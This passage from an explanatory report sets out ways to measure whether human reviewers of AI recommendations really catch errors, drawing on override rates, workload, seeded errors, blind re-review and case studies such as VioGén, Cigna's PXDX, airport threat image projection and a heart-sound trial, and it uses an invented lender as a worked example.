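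None of this works if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated. An overconfident AI might be wrong in 10% of the cases it marks as 99% certain, and good reviewers would then be right to override many of them. The lender therefore has to compare stated confidence with the results of blind re-review before it draws conclusions from the pattern.

### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén, introduced in 2007, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire with her, and a statistical formula turns the answers into a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the formula's risk level in 95%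 of cases. It concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight.

The EDPS attributes the 95% acceptance figure to the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore describes police practice before a major revision of the questionnaire in 2019. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Star in 2024, reports that officials again put acceptance at about 95%. Either practice had barely changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number.

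Accepting a score also doesn't always mean agreeing with it. According to Eticas, officers could raise a score but never lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it and would have been counted in the 95%. This rule seems to conflict with a case that del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes, though the rule may have been different at the time. The software rated a woman's risk as low, and officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level, without further inquiries. In 2020 Spain's National High Court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the poor protection she had received. In an override count, the officers' change to the rating would have looked like independent human judgement.

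Figures on later violence are not enough to judge how well officers checked the scores. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The New York Times found that 55 of the 98 murdered women whose cases a judicial review covered had scored negligible or low. These results are grave, but a risk level is a probability, so some women at low risk will be attacked even if every score is right. Judging the officers would require knowing how many scores they had good grounds to raise.

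The ministry dismissed the audit as lacking academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. This is a fair objection to the audit's findings about women's experiences, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure, which came from another source. The ministry had itself refused to give Eticas the data for a fuller study.

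A new protocol followed in January 2025, under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The updated software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials said the update had long been planned and that VioGén had helped reduce repeat attacks. The reported changes mostly concern the software and cooperation between agencies, rather than how officers check a score. Eticas had proposed that officers justify their decision in writing whether they kept the score or raised it, which would mean that overriding a score took no more paperwork than accepting it.

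Between 2014 and 2019, Polish public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This account is second-hand and includes no override rate, so it is unclear how common such bans were. But in an office with a ban, an override rate of zero would have been evidence only of the ban. An organisation that finds a rate near zero should first ask its reviewers whether they believe they are allowed to disagree.

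### Workload and review time

An organisation can work out whether careful review is possible before a single case arrives:

Minutes available per case = reviewers × review minutes per day × working days ÷ cases

The lender has 120,000 minutes of review time a quarter. With 10,000 cases, reviewers have 12 minutes for each case and handle about 17 a day each. With 30,000 cases and the same staff, they have four minutes for each case and handle 50 a day each.

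Suppose again that a careful review takes 11 minutes. Reviewing all 30,000 cases would then take 330,000 minutes, which is the work of 28 reviewers. Ten reviewers spending the full 11 minutes on each case would get through about 10,900, or 36%. A manager who triples the volume without hiring anyone must therefore either leave almost two-thirds of cases unreviewed or cut the time for each to about a third of what it needs, even though the written procedure may still require a thorough review of every case.

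Cases per reviewer is a useful warning of this problem, but it does harm when used as a productivity target. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income matching to claim back welfare payments, and staff were supposed to check the debt notices. The EDPS recounts that many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

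Average review time can hide how little time most cases get. If a lender's reviewers spend two minutes on each of 8,000 cases and 52 minutes on each of the other 2,000, the average is 12 minutes but the median is two. The reviewers may be skimming, or they may be sensibly saving their time for difficult applicants, so the lender has to look at which cases got the long reviews.

It also needs a floor, meaning the shortest time in which an experienced person can read the necessary documents. The floor depends on the task. In an example from the EDPS, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. The lender can time a few experienced reviewers on each type of loan, then report the share of reviews that fall below the floor. Those reviews can't have been complete, but longer ones may also be inadequate, because the reviewer could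 have been doing something else or have read everything and trusted the AI anyway.

The best-known case of very short reviews is at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of Cigna's PXDX system, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the insurer accepts for it and flags mismatches for denial. Company doctors sign the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 at a time.

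Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, at one minute per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give ProPublica more detail. Two members of Cigna health plans later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, as state rules require. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit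 "highly questionable".

If the 1.2-second average is right, doctors had no time to read patients' records, which is strong evidence that they weren't exercising judgement on individual claims. The denials may still have been correct. The former executive who developed PXDX told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse, and a matching rule could be right most of the time. Measuring how many denials were mistaken would require reopening a sample of files.

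### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers who receive similar cases should have similar override rates. The simplest way to make their cases comparable is to assign them at random. Otherwise, a reviewer who specialises in self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to assess, may look stricter than colleagues only because their files are different.

Chance alone also produces differences between reviewers' override rates. Each of the lender's ten reviewers sees about 1,000 cases a quarter, so at a 4% override rate each would make about 40 overrides. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about six, so roughly 19 reviewers in 20 should make between 28 and 52. In a team of ten, somebody will fall outside that range by chance about once every two or three quarters. A reviewer with 30 overrides is therefore unremarkable, but 15 is low enough to discuss with the reviewer.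 Weekly comparisons are nearly worthless because each reviewer would make only three or four overrides a week.

Reviewers with similar override rates can still disagree about which recommendations to override. Teams A and B can have overridden at most 100 of the same cases (50 wrong recommendations and 50 correct ones), so they disagreed on at least 600. The lender could still truthfully report that the teams agreed on up to 94% of the 10,000 recommendations, because both accepted most of them. Of the 700 or more cases that at least one team overrode, both overrode no more than about 14%. This second figure is much more informative because it excludes the cases both teams accepted.

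To calculate it, the lender needs two people to judge the same case without knowing each other's decision, which the EDPS describes as a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle". Comparing decisions on a few hundred random cases a quarter would be enough to reveal serious disagreement. The comparison would not show who was right, and a team that accepts every recommendation will agree perfectly.

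### Escalations and appeals

A reviewer escalates a case by passing it to a more senior colleague. Suppose escalations at the lender fall from 300 in one quarter to 120 in the next. Reviewers may have grown more confident, the cases may have become clearer, or a senior colleague may have started complaining about interruptions. The lender can narrow down the cause by recording how each escalation ended. Suppose senior colleagues rejected the AI's recommendation in 90 of the first 300. If they now reject it in 84 of 120, reviewers have mostly stopped escalating cases that didn't need it. If they reject it in 36 of 120, and the AI hasn't improved, reviewers are also holding back cases in which the AI was wrong.

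The lender should also ask reviewers to give a reason when they escalate a case, chosen from a short list such as missing documents, a suspected AI error or an unusual applicant. Fewer escalations for suspected errors may be a good sign, but fewer for unusual applicants probably means that reviewers have begun to decide those cases alone. Even a complete record of escalations omits errors that looked normal to the reviewer.

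People who appeal have a strong reason to find the error and often know facts that the file lacks. But few people appeal. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose 5% of the 3,000 applicants whom the lender refuses each quarter appeal, and it reverses 15 of those 150 decisions. The reversal rate is 10% of appeals, or 0.5% of refusals. The lender wrongly refused 15 people if nobody else had grounds for complaint, or 300 if the others had grounds as often as those who appealed. The appeal figures are compatible with either number, and applicants whom the lender wrongly approved have little reason to appeal.

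A low reversal rate may also mean that the appeal panel repeats the original mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. ProPublica reports that an outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. Until then, his case would have counted as a correct denial in Cigna's internal figures.

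The lender will learn more from reading its 15 reversed cases than from the percentage. Each is a confirmed error, and the log records who reviewed it, how long they took and how confident the AI was. If most of the 15 were reviewed in less time than the floor, the lender should check reviewers' workload first. If reviewers spent a normal amount of time on them, the lender should find out what the reviewers overlooked.

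## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Seeded errors and blind re-review give an organisation what its logs lack, which is a set of cases with a known right answer. Seeding is cheaper, but it tests only for mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. Blind re-review can turn up unexpected mistakes, at the price of many hours of skilled work for each one. (All of the lender's figures below are invented.)

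### Sensitivity and response bias

Reviewers can catch more errors just by overriding more often. Signal detection theory therefore distinguishes between sensitivity (how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and response bias (how readily they override). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In their account, effective oversight requires both reliable error detection and effective intervention, and the theory describes detection.

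In signal detection theory, each case arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides the recommendation when suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) shows where the cut-off lies.

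d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.INV. These are the results for the two teams described earlier, which had the same override rate of 4%:

| Invented figures for the example lender | Team A | Team B |
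|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| z(catch rate) | 0.52 | −1.28 |
| z(false override rate) | −2.56 | −1.79 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Response bias, c | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A d′ of zero would mean that a team overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. Team B's d′ is not far above zero, while Team A distinguishes right from wrong recommendations well. Both teams have a positive c, so they lean towards accepting recommendations, which is sensible when 95% of them are right.

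Suppose Team A's manager demands a catch rate of 85%, and the team reaches it by lowering its cut-off and changing nothing else. With d′ still at 3.1, the false override rate rises from 0.5% to about 2%. The team would catch 75 more errors but overturn about 190 correct recommendations instead of 50, so wrong decisions after review would rise from 200 to nearly 270. The lender might still prefer this if a missed error does far more damage than a false override. To catch more errors with fewer false overrides, the team would need a higher d′.

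A manager can shift response bias with instructions or incentives, but sensitivity depends on what reviewers can see and how well they can use it. Gaube and colleagues list several things that impede detection, including badly designed interfaces, poorly presented cues, too little viewing time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training.

The formula for d′ assumes that reviewers' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, which may not be true of loan files. It also gives an infinite d′ if reviewers catch every error in a test. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. It is safest to report d′ next to the catch rate and false override rate, which any manager can understand.

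### Placing seeded errors in the queue

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Neely (2026) advises executives to test their human oversight by seeding known errors and measuring how often reviewers catch them, and to set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The advice is sound, but it doesn't explain how to choose the errors, and that choice largely determines how many the reviewers catch.

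The lender's quality team could run the test like this:

1. Collect closed loan files on which two senior credit officers independently agree about the right decision.
2. Attach a wrong AI recommendation to 100 of them each quarter, choosing the type and severity of each error from mistakes that the AI has really made.
3. Attach a correct recommendation to another 100, which serve as controls.
4. Scatter all 200 at random among the quarter's real cases, and mark them in a field that reviewers cannot see.
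5. Program the payment and correspondence systems to refuse any case with that mark.
6. Record the reviewer's final decision and the reason for it.
7. Tell the reviewer the result, and show them the evidence that they missed.

The controls provide the false override rate needed to calculate d′, and they stop reviewers from learning that any file with an oddly old date must contain an error. Closed files are safer to use than live ones because no applicant is waiting for a decision. The team still has to change names and dates, and make sure that former customers aren't sent letters about loans they didn't request.

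The lender also has to exclude test cases from its other statistics. If Team A catches 70 of the 100 seeded errors, counting those overrides would raise its recorded override rate from 4% to about 4.6%.

Each type of error needs its own result. Here is one possible quarter:

| Seeded error (invented figures) | Harm if missed | Placed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary has stopped, AI recommends approval | Unaffordable loan | 40 | 34 (85%) |
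| AI counts one debt twice and recommends refusal | Wrongful refusal | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| AI treats a seasonal dip in income as permanent and recommends refusal | Wrongful refusal | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| All | | 100 | 70 (70%) |

Reviewers caught 70% of the errors overall, but they did much worse on errors involving seasonal workers. The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. If 60% of the AI's real errors involved seasonal workers and each of the other two kinds made up 20%, the same reviewers would catch about 57% of them.

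The severity of an error also affects whether reviewers catch it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A quality team that plants only glaring errors will therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors.

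The same study found that experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Some experts may have had no reason to change their ratings because they were already correct. The lender, however, should score the final decision, because a reviewer who notices a problem and still approves the loan has prevented nothing. The recorded reason helps to separate reviewers who found the planted fault from those who rejected the case on a hunch.

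### What airports have learned from seeding

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it.

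Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. This rare comparison is valuable because it checks an artificial test against something very close to the real task.

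Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. The average pass rate was 79%, and a TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 85%. But screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, probably because some projections look artificial and are too easy to spot. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of the projections to find 90% of real threats.

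In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. The newer study is much larger, but it covers a single airport. The lender can reasonably conclude that seeded errors show whether reviewers are improving and which kinds of error they miss, but that the catch rate probably overestimates the share of real errors they catch.

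The scores are also an unreliable measure of individual reviewers unless each person has taken many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They needed about 100 tests per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Where a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. A lender's reviewer who gets ten seeded errors a quarter would need more than five years to take that many tests. The exact requirement depends on how much reviewers differ, but one quarter's results are clearly not enough to justify disciplining anyone.

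Over the four years, the airport's TIP scores rose and became less useful for telling screeners apart. The data do not show whether the screeners improved or came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. An earlier paper, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find in practice. The lender's quality team should retire files after a few uses and keep adding errors from recent cases.

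### How much a test result can prove

Suppose reviewers catch 70 of the quarter's 100 seeded errors. Another 100 errors of the same kind might have produced 65 or 76. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves: if the lender repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true catch rate. For n tests and a share p caught, Wilson's formula gives a good approximation:

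[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 70% | About 60% to 78% |
| 23 of 33 | 70% | About 53% to 83% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | About 48% to 85% |

The middle row shows what the lender would have for the whole team after one month, and the last row shows what it would have for one reviewer after six months. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 errors may be excellent or may be missing half of all errors. The team's monthly figure can reveal a collapse in performance, but a fall from 70% to 60% from one month to the next could easily be due to chance.

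The same caution applies to a perfect result. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so catching all 60 doesn't rule out a miss rate near 5%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough estimate of the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect result. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

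These intervals account only for chance variation. They assume that the tests are independent, but giving the same ten files to ten reviewers yields much less information than using 100 different files. They also don't correct for seeded errors that are too easy to catch, so a quality team could seed 1,000 obvious mistakes and get a very precise estimate that overstates how often reviewers catch real errors.

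### Blind re-review

In blind re-review, the quality team gives a second reader a random sample of real, finished cases, with the earlier answers and any comments that hint at them removed. If the two decisions differ, a third person decides the case without knowing who gave which answer.

The second reader isn't looking for any particular fault, so this method can expose errors that nobody thought to seed. For example, the AI might misread maternity pay without anyone noticing until a second reader, working from the payslips, reaches a different answer.

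Re-reading a random sample takes a long time because the AI is seldom wrong. A sample of 400 cases contains only about 20 wrong recommendations, of which Team A would have caught about 14. At 11 minutes a case, the second reading takes 73 hours and produces the wide interval in the last row of the table above. To find 100 wrong recommendations, the lender would have to re-read 2,000 cases, which takes 367 hours. Reviewing the 200 seeded cases and controls takes about 37 hours, plus the quality team's preparation time.

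A quicker but partial check is for the quality team to re-read 100 of a team's overrides, which takes about 18 hours. About 88 of Team A's would be right, compared with 12 or 13 of Team B's. That is enough to tell the two teams apart, but finding out how many errors either team missed requires reading the cases that reviewers accepted.

Second readers make mistakes too. If they get 3% of cases wrong, a sample of 400 will contain about 12 false disagreements, in addition to the eight or so cases that Team A did decide wrongly. Without the third reader, the lender's estimate of wrong decisions would be more than twice as high.

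A third reviewer can't help when the first two make the same mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who labelled images and found that they missed more targets when targets were rare. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors but did not remove this pattern. In one condition, where only 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling raised the miss rate. This can happen because a majority vote is wrong whenever most of the voters are wrong. If three people each independently miss 60% of targets, their majority vote misses about 65%.

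This problem should affect blind re-review of loans less, because the second reader chooses between approval and refusal, which are both common, instead of looking for a rare AI error. But if the whole firm misunderstands the credit policy, all three readers will agree on the wrong answer. Occasionally using an outside credit specialist as a second reader gives some protection against this.

### When the AI gets worse and physicians barely notice

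So far the AI's error rate has stayed at 5%, but reviewers also need to cope when a system that used to work begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired the sound from one recording with the picture from another, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

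The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have overturned some correct recommendations. The published averages imply a false override rate between about 10% and 21%, depending on how many of the AI's few errors they caught. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so their catch rate was also 58%, while random guessing would have given a catch rate of 50%.

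Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not help overall. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of their initial answers showed no significant decline over the four blocks, so they often had the right answer and then abandoned it. The lender's indicator for abandoned corrections measures this. The trial suggests that the lender should keep measuring it, but shouldn't rely on hiding the recommendation at first to prevent it.

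Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers had not become less accurate. The system's advertised 96% accuracy may have contributed.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on its reviewers to report that a model is failing. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers, who can follow patterns across many patients, may be better able to detect a decline.

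The trial took place in a laboratory, the blocks always came in the same order, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. The last block is also hard to interpret because either the mismatched sound and picture or the wrong recommendations could have lowered accuracy. In the group that answered first, participants' initial answers stayed steady despite the mismatch, which suggests that the recommendations were the main cause in that group.

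Neely would not expect a credit officer who approves fifty outputs a day to do better than these physicians. This is a guess, and it may be wrong because the physicians had little besides a recording, while a credit officer has bank statements and payslips that may contradict the AI.

### A software fault that served as a test

Evidence about reviewers with that kind of information comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child welfare hotline have used a tool that gives each reported case a risk score from 1 to 20. The staff decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending somebody to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

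The county later discovered that a software fault had fed the tool incorrect data, often zeros in place of the real values in a family's records, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. In effect, the fault had tested workers with errors in live cases, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose.

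Workers screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled as mandatory, and 57% of those that received the label only because of the fault. The difference was much larger for some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underrated cases and 15% of the others in that range, so the workers had good grounds for concern.

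These workers did not follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that they could still find the correct information in the original records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff might not do as well. The study could not test either explanation because it looked back at past events.

The study also doesn't provide a catch rate. The recalculated score is a better prediction, but still only a prediction, and a worker may have had good reasons to investigate a family with a low one. Most of the original scores were also close to the recalculated ones. The results do suggest that people can sometimes correct an AI, and that access to independent evidence may be a large part of the reason.

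Any organisation can use its own faults in the same way, without planting errors. If the lender finds that a broken data feed distorted its AI's recommendations for three days in May, it should first correct the affected decisions about customers. It can then calculate how often reviewers overrode the faulty recommendations.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In both the heart-sound trial and the mammogram experiment described earlier, the AI was wrong much more often than most organisations would tolerate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the mammogram figures. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the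 figures were 80% and 20%.

People miss a larger share of targets in visual search when targets are rare, which suggests that reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, extended the finding to hazards in traffic.

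Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to reduce the effect, such as showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, filming them while they searched, and making them wait before answering. The evidence on whether a second searcher helps is mixed.

Seeding seems to help. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a target in one display out of ten. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays. These were either scattered among the others, with a known target in every one, or grouped halfway through, with a known target in half of them. The students got feedback on each added display. They found more of the real targets in these blocks, with no significant rise in false alarms.

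In later experiments, the benefit grew when the extra targets resembled the real ones, and it seemed to depend on targets feeling more common rather than on the feedback alone. If this carries over to loan files, seeded errors about missing salaries will make reviewers better at noticing missing salaries but may do little to help them notice other errors. Reading a file is a different task from finding a letter on a screen, so the effect is not established for credit officers, but it is still a reason for the lender to vary its seeded errors.

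Reviewers who know that the queue contains tests may work more carefully than they otherwise would, so the results apply to oversight with seeding in place. If the lender stops seeding after a good year, it can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

Incentives may also make oversight harder. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that almost all the effort of checking is wasted when the AI is almost always right. An employer therefore has to pay more for the same vigilance as the AI improves. Seeded errors partly address this by giving reviewers something to find even in a quarter when the AI makes few mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues, citing Rieger and Manzey's work on time pressure, also expect fatigue and competing demands to make oversight harder in practice than in their laboratory.

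### Objections to seeding

Some staff will object that seeded errors are a trick. The lender can remove most of the deception by telling reviewers that the programme exists, how many cases it includes and what happens to the results, and keeping secret only which cases are tests. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored their performance.

How a lender uses the results matters as much as the announcement. The US Transportation Security Administration says on its *Covert Testing* page that its tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures or technology, rather than to catch an officer missing an object. Staff may reasonably be sceptical, since Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores. A lender that wants honest cooperation should publish results for the team, give individual results only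 to the reviewer concerned, and begin by asking what the missed cases had in common. In the invented quarter above, reviewers missed 18 of the 30 errors about seasonal income. The lender should check whether the screen shows reviewers more than three months of earnings before it reprimands ten people for those misses.

The tests add little to the reviewers' workload. The 200 test cases take 2,200 minutes a quarter, or 1.8% of the reviewers' time, and the lender should include them when it calculates the workload ratio. A manager will be tempted to suspend the tests whenever the team falls behind, which is when reviewers are most likely to miss errors and the lender most needs the evidence. If time is very short, it is better to halve the number of tests and accept a wider interval than to suspend them.

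The last complaint, that seeding tests only for known errors, is correct. The lender can reduce the problem by seeding every new kind of error found through blind re-review, appeals or customer complaints. It can also compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors with how often they catch the real errors found in blind re-review. If they catch 90 of 100 seeded errors but only ten of the 20 real errors in the re-review sample, the 95% intervals for the two catch rates are about 83% to 94% and 30% to 70%. The gap is then unlikely to be due to chance, and the quality team should rebuild its library of seeded errors from the ten that reviewers missed.

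## Measuring whether human review improves outcomes

Reviewers can catch most of an AI's errors and still leave the organisation with more wrong decisions than before, because they also overturn some correct outputs. To find out whether review does net good, an organisation needs the catch rate and false override rate, which it can estimate with seeded errors and blind re-review, and the AI's own error rate. (The lender's figures below are again invented.)

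### The break-even point

Suppose an AI makes N recommendations with an error rate of e, and its reviewers have a catch rate of h and a false override rate of f. They miss Ne(1 − h) of the AI's errors and add N(1 − e)f of their own:

Errors after review = N[e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

Without review, the lender makes 500 wrong decisions a quarter. Team A misses 150 of these errors and adds 50, which leaves 200. Team B misses 450 and adds 350, which leaves 800, so the lender would do better without Team B.

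Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds:

eh = (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of all cases in which reviewers rightly override the AI, and the right side is the share in which they wrongly override it. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In Team A, 87.5% of overrides are right, compared with 12.5% in Team B.

Re-reading 100 randomly chosen overrides, as described earlier, can therefore show whether review does more good than harm. If 88 prove right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct overrides is about 80% to 93%, well above half. This check works for yes-or-no decisions, but reviewers who also set the size of the loan can replace one wrong answer with another.

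Solving the equation for e gives the break-even AI error rate, f ÷ (h + f), which is about 0.75% for Team A and 27% for Team B.

### Where review does the most good

The lender's AI is wrong in 5% of cases overall, but much more often when its confidence is low than when it is high. If Team A's catch rate and false override rate are the same at every confidence level, as in the earlier example, nearly all the benefit of review comes from cases where the AI is less confident.

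| Stated confidence (invented figures) | Recommendations | Errors removed | Errors added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 224 | 7 | 217 |
| 95% | 2,400 | 84 | 12 | 72 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 42 | 31 | 11 |

The lender spends 60% of its review time on the cases in the last row and gets less than 4% of the benefit from them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a related rule for systems that hand some cases to a person. The handover improves accuracy only if the person is right more often on those cases than the AI would have been. In an environmental case study, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was about 93%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

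If developers improve the lender's AI until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, and Team A's rates stay fixed, the team will remove 70 of the 100 errors and add about 52. At 11 minutes a case, the review time for each error avoided will rise from about six hours to about 100.

Team A's rates would probably change, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the team would remove 50 errors and add 52. Reviewers who learn to trust a better AI might also overturn fewer correct recommendations, which would help. The lender can't tell in advance which change will be larger, so it should remeasure both rates after every major update to the model.

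### Weighting errors by severity

A plain count of errors gives a wrongly refused holiday loan the same weight as a mortgage that leads to a family losing its home. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, criticises evaluations of software that reads financial documents for the same reason, because they count a misread letter in a paragraph as much as a misplaced decimal point in an amount. He proposes sending a case to a reviewer only if the loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review and of the errors that remain. His paper is theoretical and reports no trial.

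The break-even condition needs only small changes to include severity:

ehL > (1 − e)fM + C

L is the average harm from an AI error that reviewers catch, M is the average harm from a false override, and C is the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units.

Suppose the lender's AI improves again and makes only 50 errors a quarter, five of which are grave because they would grant a loan that ruins the borrower. Team A removes 35 errors and adds about 52, so counting all errors equally, the lender should stop reviewing. If reviewers catch 70% of the grave errors, however, they prevent an average of 3.5 a quarter, along with 31.5 ordinary ones. Leaving aside the cost of reviewers' time, review is then worthwhile if a grave error is more than about six times as bad as an ordinary one. Many people would accept that it is without settling on an exact weight.

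Reviewers can make grave errors too. If three of the 52 false overrides each turn a correct refusal into a ruinous loan, review is worthwhile only if a grave error is at least 35 times as bad as an ordinary one. The lender therefore has to sort false overrides by severity as carefully as it sorts the AI's mistakes.

With a weighted total, a team could offset errors that ruined a few borrowers by making many trivial corrections. Lonkar would set a separate limit for critical errors that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The lender can do the same by reporting grave errors on their own line.

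### Ways to establish the effect

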